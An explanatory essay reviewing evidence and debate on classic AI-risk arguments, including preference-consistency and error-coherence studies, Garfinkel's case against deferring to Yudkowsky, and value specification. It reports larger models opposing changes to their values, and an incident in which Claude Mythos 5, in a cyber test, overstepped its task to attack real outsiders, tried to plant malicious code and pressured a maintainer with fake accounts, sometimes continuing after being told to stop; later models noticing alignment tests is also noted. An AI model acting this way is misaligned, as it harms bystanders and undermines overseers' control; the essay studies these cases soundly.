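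Some of the preferences were unwelcome. GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued lives in some countries many times more than lives in others. Larger models were also more opposed to having their values changed, a drive that Omohundro called preserving one's utility function.

However, a forced choice can create a preference where there was none. When Ariba Khan and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) let GPT-4o answer that two groups of lives mattered equally, much of the apparent ranking disappeared. These results also come from questionnaires, and a model may behave differently when carrying out a task.

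Mazeika's results support one premise of the argument, that consistency increases with capability, but not the reason theorists gave for it. No trader was exploiting the less consistent models, and a network that predicts human writing well will learn human rankings of outcomes, most of which are transitive.

### Errors on harder tasks

*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), by Alexander Hägele and colleagues in Anthropic's fellowship programme, points the other way. It asks whether models that fail do so in a consistent direction, as an agent with the wrong goal would, or in scattered ways. The team gave models the same task many times and divided the error into bias, the part that all attempts share, and variance, the part that changes from one attempt to the next. They defined incoherence as the share of the error due to variance:

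incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 7 has a squared bias of 9, no variance and an incoherence of 0. A model that answers 4, 10 and 16 is right on average, so all of its error is variance and its incoherence is 1. A model that answers 5, 7 and 9 has a squared bias of 9 and a variance of 2.7, so its incoherence is about 0.23.

Hägele and colleagues tested models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. The longer a model reasoned or acted, the more incoherent its errors became. Larger models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy tasks, but about as incoherent or more so on hard tasks. The team concluded that failures of future AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

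This is evidence against the picture behind the theorem, in which better systems approach an optimal policy for some fixed goal. It is weaker than it sounds, because incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, and that share can rise while the total error falls. If a larger model cuts its squared bias from 9 to 1 and its variance from 3 to 2, its incoherence rises from 25% to 67%, even though both kinds of error have shrunk. The tasks also had right answers that the models were mostly trying to give. Scattered mistakes on a science exam are weak evidence of whether a model would reliably protect itself if it had a reason to.

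The two studies don't directly contradict each other. Mazeika and colleagues asked short questions about preferences, while Hägele and colleagues looked at errors in long tasks. A model can express stable preferences when asked and still act inconsistently over a long task.

### The Mythos 5 incident

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models in one of its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people and organisations outside the exercise. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, this happened in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the ten involved Claude Mythos 5, out of 43 runs with that model. The models had internet access and ran without the usual cyber safeguards. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used fake accounts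 to pressure its maintainer. No real-world harm resulted.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in simulation. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's notes on its earlier work, suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. The more they added, the more often Mythos 5 said, when asked directly, that an attack would hurt a real person and was out of bounds, but it still attacked in every run they observed. It usually stopped only when they added a section telling it not to attack, and even then it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

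The institute also built 100 other simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while the other six models ranged from 0% to 8%. Later Claude models did so rarely or never, but they also noticed more often that they were being tested for alignment, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement is real. GPT-6 Astra's figure is also hard to interpret because it usually stated in its reasoning that the results of its actions were fabricated.

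This incident looks more like the old prediction than any other evidence so far. An AI with a limited task sought access and influence that nobody had given it, and treated a person as a means of getting them. When Mythos 5 held back in the 100 scenarios, it mainly cited practical obstacles, which suggests that a more capable model with the same tendencies would have gone further.

Even so, the model's motive was probably narrow. Järviniemi and colleagues think it was trying to complete its assigned task, though they say this is difficult to establish. Omohundro described this kind of reasoning, in which an agent pursues access because its task requires it. Turner's theorem is about the share of all possible goals for which power is useful, so an incident involving one goal can't confirm it. Mythos 5 also didn't behave like an agent with a single utility function. Such an agent would rank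 hurting a bystander the same way whether it was answering a question or doing a job.

The gap between what models say and what they do is also a problem for some of the theory's critics. Thorstad had argued that language models understand morality too well to pursue a badly specified goal at any cost. When he asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible, it refused to give everyone tumours for research. Mythos 5 could also give the right answer when asked.

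## Should the record on capabilities change trust in alignment forecasts?

Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI were mostly wrong about how people would build general AI. They also forecast that it would be extremely hard to align, and nobody can fully check that forecast until much more capable systems exist. Until then, readers can judge it by the record on capabilities, but how reasonable this is depends on how much the forecasts about capabilities and alignment have in common.

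### Garfinkel's case against deference

In April 2022 Yudkowsky announced, ostensibly as an April Fool's joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity", because humanity was obviously not going to solve alignment (quoted in Kraus 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, thought the post was changing people's minds through Yudkowsky's reputation, since it contained few new arguments. Garfinkel took the danger seriously, and put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a few per cent. But his response, *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, argues that Yudkowsky's much higher estimate deserves no more weight than that of anyone else who is smart and has thought about the subject for a long time.

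Besides the plans for a seed AI and the debate with Hanson, Garfinkel cites a forecast Yudkowsky made in 1999, when he was about 20. Yudkowsky expected advanced nanotechnology no later than 2010 and thought it would probably destroy humanity unless superintelligence came first. By the early 2010s he put the chance of doom from AI at around 50%, based on arguments that Garfinkel thinks had large gaps. The nanotechnology forecast is the oldest of these examples, but it may be the most relevant because it was a confident prediction of catastrophe rather than a misjudgement about software or hardware.

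Garfinkel called his examples "cherry-picked" and said a full review would look better for Yudkowsky. He thought choosing them this way was fair because Yudkowsky was already widely respected and often drew attention to his own successes. But it greatly weakens the evidence. Suppose a reliable forecaster gets 30% of predictions wrong and an unreliable one gets 60% wrong. If someone picks six predictions at random and all six are wrong, that result is 2⁶ = 64 times as likely for the unreliable forecaster. But if each has made 30 predictions, a critic who looks only for failures can expect to find about nine for the reliable forecaster and 18 for the unreliable one, so the critic could easily list six for either.

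After a long discussion, Garfinkel accepted that he had not properly defended his claim about how much to defer, and wished he had explained that his examples were the first that came to mind. He still saw a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions, and added that the first person to take an idea seriously is not necessarily the best judge of how likely it is to be true.

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected that anyone who works on new problems will have a mixed record, and that people with cleaner records have mostly avoided big claims. He agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but preferred to correct for this and then give Yudkowsky's whole worldview some weight. Suppose Yudkowsky is 90% confident in the claims behind a project and Ngo is 10% confident. Ngo might halve Yudkowsky's figure to 45%, then give it a weight of 30% and his own figure a weight of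 70%. This gives 0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.1, or about 21%, roughly twice Ngo's own figure. Ngo thought a factor of two would rarely change a funding decision in such an uncertain field.

Shah replied that the differences are often much larger. If AI is 99.99% likely to kill everyone, preventing another cause of extinction, such as an engineered pandemic, matters in only one future in 10,000, but if the chance is below 50%, it matters in more than half of futures. Shah is right that a donor choosing between these causes needs a good estimate of the probability. Ngo's approach makes more sense for a researcher deciding which arguments to study closely.

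### How much should one failure count?

Bayes's rule can also show how much a failed forecast should reduce trust in a theory. Suppose someone gives even odds that formal models such as AIXI are informative about advanced AI, meaning that real systems will behave much as the models do. People who relied on an informative theory could still have failed to foresee deep learning, because a theory of what capable agents do may give little guidance on how to build them. Suppose the probability of this failure was 0.6 if the theory is informative and 0.9 if it is not. The probability that the theory is informative is now

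(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.30 / 0.75 = 0.40

Trust in the theorists' alignment forecasts falls only from 50% to 40%. If they had correctly predicted deep learning, the same assumptions would have raised it to 80%. A success would have changed trust more than the failure did because success was unlikely whether or not their alignment forecasts deserved trust.

The answer depends heavily on the figure of 0.6.

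| Chance of missing deep learning if the theory is informative | Trust after the miss |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 25% |
| 0.1 | 10% |

The right row depends on the claim. Hutter expected practical systems to come from approximating his equation, so anyone who counts that expectation as part of the theory should choose a low figure. Ring and Orseau's argument about the delusion box concerns what a reward maximiser would do, not how people would build one, so a figure near 0.9 is reasonable and the failure hardly matters.

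Yudkowsky also underrated computing power and overrated small teams. If all three mistakes were independent and each had the same odds as in the calculation above, trust would fall to about 23%. But someone who expects deep insights to matter most will naturally expect a small team and modest hardware to be enough, so the three mistakes are not much stronger evidence than one.

### Theorems and forecasts

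Defenders of the formal work can correctly reply that a theorem about an ideal agent, such as Turner's, is not a forecast of engineering, so the rise of deep learning can't refute it. But applying the theorem to real machines still requires the premise that they will come to resemble the ideal agent.

A forecast can change a great deal while the theorem stays the same. Suppose a system has a 90% chance of resisting correction if it resembles the ideal agent and a 20% chance if it doesn't. If the chance of resemblance is 80%, the overall chance of resistance is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 76%. If the chance of resemblance is 30%, the overall chance of resistance falls to 41%.

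In the 2000s, researchers could expect a general AI to resemble the theoretical ideal by design, because programmers might start from the AIXI equation or write a utility function into the code. Deep learning systems are not built that way. The case for resemblance now depends on the claim that training, competition or self-improvement will push systems towards the ideal anyway, and the evidence from language models is mixed. The record on capabilities therefore does affect the alignment forecast, because the forecast assumes that real systems will resemble the ideal, but it leaves the mathematics unchanged.

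Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, found the same kind of gap in an older argument. The philosopher John Lucas had argued that AI is impossible because any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic contains a true sentence it cannot prove. They pointed out that Lucas had tacitly assumed that a real program on a real machine is more like a logically omniscient formal agent than like a person. They also judged Omohundro's paper on AI drives to be much better as a warning about what could happen than as a statement of what must happen, and useful as a simplified model for further predictions.

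Armstrong and colleagues also concluded that predictions based on models are better than those based on expert judgement. This is some support for formal work, because a critic can check a model's assumptions one at a time. But the models they discuss include Moore's law, which had decades of supporting data. They suggest testing a model by imagining that history had gone slightly differently. Moore's law does well on this test, since it's hard to think of a plausible history in which technological civilisation survives and the trend fails. Hanson's model, which predicts the next upheaval from the dates of earlier ones such as farming and industry, does badly, because a different climate or a shortage of coal could have changed those dates.

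A theorem about ideal agents passes this test trivially. It would hold in a history without graphics chips, transformers or the internet, because its assumptions don't involve them. For the same reason, a forecaster can't use the theorem alone to work out which histories would be dangerous.

Garfinkel had raised a related problem in an interview, published by Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020) as *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*. Most possible ways to build an aeroplane leave at least one window open. With 100 windows, only one arrangement in 2¹⁰⁰ has them all closed, but engineers choose that one. Garfinkel advises looking at the process that will produce a technology and asking whether it favours benign designs. His example makes the process look more reliable than it is for AI, because anyone can see an open window, whereas a developer may not notice that a network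 has the wrong goal if the network behaves well throughout training.

### Collier's review and the replies

In their 2025 book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. In *More Was Possible*, a review in *Asterisk* magazine, Collier asks why they reached the same conclusion as in 2008, when Yudkowsky was imagining completely different machines. Collier also worries about superintelligence, but thinks the book makes a poor case.

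Collier's main example is the book's point about how modern AI systems are made. Yudkowsky and Soares expect these systems to have alien values because developers grow them through training rather than craft them by hand. But Collier notes that Yudkowsky already expected alien values in 2006, when he assumed that programmers would craft AI. She calls the book's thesis "selectively permeable to evidence" because the book cites facts about current systems only when they support it. She also suggests that training on human writing might make a system's values less alien.

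Harms (2025), who works at MIRI, disputes this in *Contra Collier on IABIED*. He says the argument was never about a particular architecture. In his view, the book discusses language models because readers know them and because they show how little developers understand about what they build. As he remembers it, the old worry was that nobody knew how to write down the right values, or how to design a process that would arrive at them. He concedes that parts of the problem look different now. People once worried about an AI that got most human values right and left out a few, but he thinks current methods are too crude to get even that close.

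They also disagree about whether developers can learn from earlier failures. Collier thinks gradual progress would give people more than one try. Harms compares the situation to deflecting an asteroid that is about to hit the Earth. Engineers can learn a lot from earlier spacecraft, but they get only one chance because failure is irreversible. In the discussion that followed, Collier admitted that she had overstated the book's reliance on a sudden intelligence explosion, but she maintained that the book's near certainty of disaster requires some kind of sharp break. She argued that if the first dangerous system closely resembles earlier ones, lessons from those might carry over, and disaster would then be likely at most.

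A forecaster can consistently expect disaster from both crafted and grown AI. Their present estimate only has to equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold after learning something new. Suppose the two kinds of AI once looked equally likely and the chance of disaster was 80%. Learning that AI would be grown could raise the estimate to 90% if learning that it would be crafted would have lowered it to 70%. Yudkowsky's estimate did rise, from around 50% in the early 2010s to near certainty by 2022.

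Collier's criticism of the near certainty is harder to answer. An argument that applies to every architecture has to rest on general premises about capable agents. Those are the premises researchers have had the most trouble applying to trained networks, so they are a weak basis for a probability close to 100%.

### Knowing human values and adopting them

People had already long disputed the effect of training AI on human writing. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) argued that language models had solved part of a problem that MIRI expected to be hard. He called this part value specification, which means producing an explicit function that people can consult and that scores outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would. An AI can understand human values without providing such a function, because it might lie or stay silent. Even if it does provide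 one, it may not care about the scores.

MIRI's earlier writing gave the impression that specification was a serious obstacle. In one of Yudkowsky's parables, a man whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to be further from its centre, and the wish comes true without keeping her safe. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the Disney film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called this fairly realistic for a fictional depiction of AI, and the first difficulty he named was that Mickey's instruction left out other things Mickey cared about.

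Barnett pointed out that GPT-4 generally does what a user means and gives sensible answers to moral questions. He expected people would soon be able to ask such a model whether an outcome was good and use the answer as a value function. Garfinkel had raised a similar possibility with Lempel and colleagues three years earlier. Nobody can write exact rules for recognising a face, but networks learn to do it from examples, and Garfinkel suggested they might learn human preferences the same way.

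Yudkowsky rejected this reading in the comments on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. He wrote that he had never, since 1996, thought a superintelligence would struggle to predict what people approve of. He considered it easy in theory to give an AI accurate beliefs, but hard to shape its preferences. In his view, the complexity of human values mattered because few possible sets of preferences would match them, so training would be unlikely to produce one by chance.

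Barnett replied that he had never attributed the first view to MIRI. He accepted another commenter's summary of the disagreement as reasonably accurate. According to that summary, human values are hard to put into a machine if they take a great many bits to write down, but once a language model exists, a very short program can refer to them by asking the model what is good. Human values may therefore have high Kolmogorov complexity on their own but low complexity given the model.

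A critic replied that a short program can also dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers, and that nobody thinks this helps with alignment. The comparison is a little unfair, since a stranger would be slow and know nothing about the situation, while a language model could be part of the system that makes the decision. But a short reference to human values is useful only if the model's judgements remain accurate when a powerful system searches for outcomes that score well. Suppose the model wrongly gives a top score to one harmful outcome in 10,000. The model would seem almost perfect in ordinary conversation. But a system that searched a million outcomes for the highest score would find about 100 of these harmful ones, and might well choose one.

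The dispute did reveal a forecasting error about the order in which AI would gain abilities. In 2010 Yudkowsky approved of a reader's remark that controlling the Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence. Rob Bensinger of MIRI later acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to reach the language ability of GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early, before it could match people at science. The order matters for alignment because developers can use a machine's grasp of human concepts well before the machine could take over.

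Later evidence partly supports both sides. When asked, o3 and Mythos 5 could recognise their own misconduct. They could specify what people wanted, as Barnett expected, but failed to act on it, which is the problem Yudkowsky considers central. The old prediction about specification still looks too pessimistic, and people who relied on it should now think alignment is somewhat easier. How much easier depends on how much of the problem was specification, and Soares had long said that most of the difficulty lay instead in getting a powerful system to pursue any chosen goal at all.

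### Was a more transparent route available?

Yudkowsky argued in the same discussion that deep learning had made alignment much less likely to succeed, because trained networks are opaque. He conceded that language models were a small improvement on other networks, since sentences in ordinary language might be central to their thinking. On this view, the forecast's failure makes the outlook worse, because the machines he had hoped for, which would have been easier to analyse, never arrived.

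As some readers objected, developers can inspect and change every number in a network, but that access doesn't tell them what the numbers do. A better objection is that a theory-first system might also have been opaque. The AIXI equation shows what the agent maximises, but the agent's beliefs are a mixture of infinitely many programs, and a clear goal can still be a bad one. Nobody has built a theory-first system with the abilities of a language model, so we can't compare today's networks with one.

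MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) describes an attempt, begun in 2017, to develop foundations for a more transparent kind of AI. MIRI wanted practical foundations that did not rely on gradient descent. The project included a search for parts of cognition that people could see into, and it involved more hands-on programming than MIRI had done before. MIRI never published most of the work. In December 2020, Soares, then the executive director, wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to make it their main focus. He did not know whether to blame the team's execution, the difficulty of the subject or flaws in the theory.

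MIRI spent about $7.4 million in 2020 and strongly wanted a transparent design, but it could not find one in three years. This weakens the argument that deep learning displaced a safer alternative, though only modestly, because MIRI was small and secretive, and other researchers could not build on its work. MIRI concluded that it needed a new plan and remained just as pessimistic about most other proposals. By the time of *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, it had turned towards policy and public outreach.

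### Why formal work continues

The project that MIRI gave up was separate from its work on the mathematics of agents, and some of that work went on. In the same update, MIRI named two pieces as its most interesting public research of 2020. Both deal with known defects of ideal agents like AIXI:

- Cartesian frames, by Scott Garrabrant, drop the assumption of a fixed boundary between an agent and its environment. Where the boundary lies depends on how one divides up a physical situation.
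- Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, describes how to reason when the true environment may not be among one's hypotheses. AIXI faces this problem whenever the world contains another AIXI.

Hutter's programme has also continued with *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, in which Cole Wyeth and Hutter extend AIXI to goals other than collecting reward. This is difficult because some programs in Solomonoff's mixture stop producing output, so the probabilities of the possible next observations add up to less than 1. The missing probability can be interpreted as the chance that the agent dies, but Wyeth and Hutter argue that it is just as natural to interpret it as ignorance about what comes next.

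The choice of interpretation can change what an agent does. Suppose an action leads to an outcome worth 10 with probability 0.5 and to one worth 4 with probability 0.3, leaving 0.2 unassigned. If the unassigned 0.2 means death, and death is worth 0, the action is worth 5 + 1.2 = 6.2. If it means ignorance, a cautious agent assumes the worse of the two outcomes and gets 5 + 1.2 + 0.8 = 7. The agent would accept a guaranteed 6.5 instead of the action under the first interpretation but refuse it under the second.

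This kind of work could make forecasts more reliable if it removes assumptions that real systems violate. But Wyeth and Hutter's agent still has a fixed goal, so it explains emergent misalignment no better than AIXI does.
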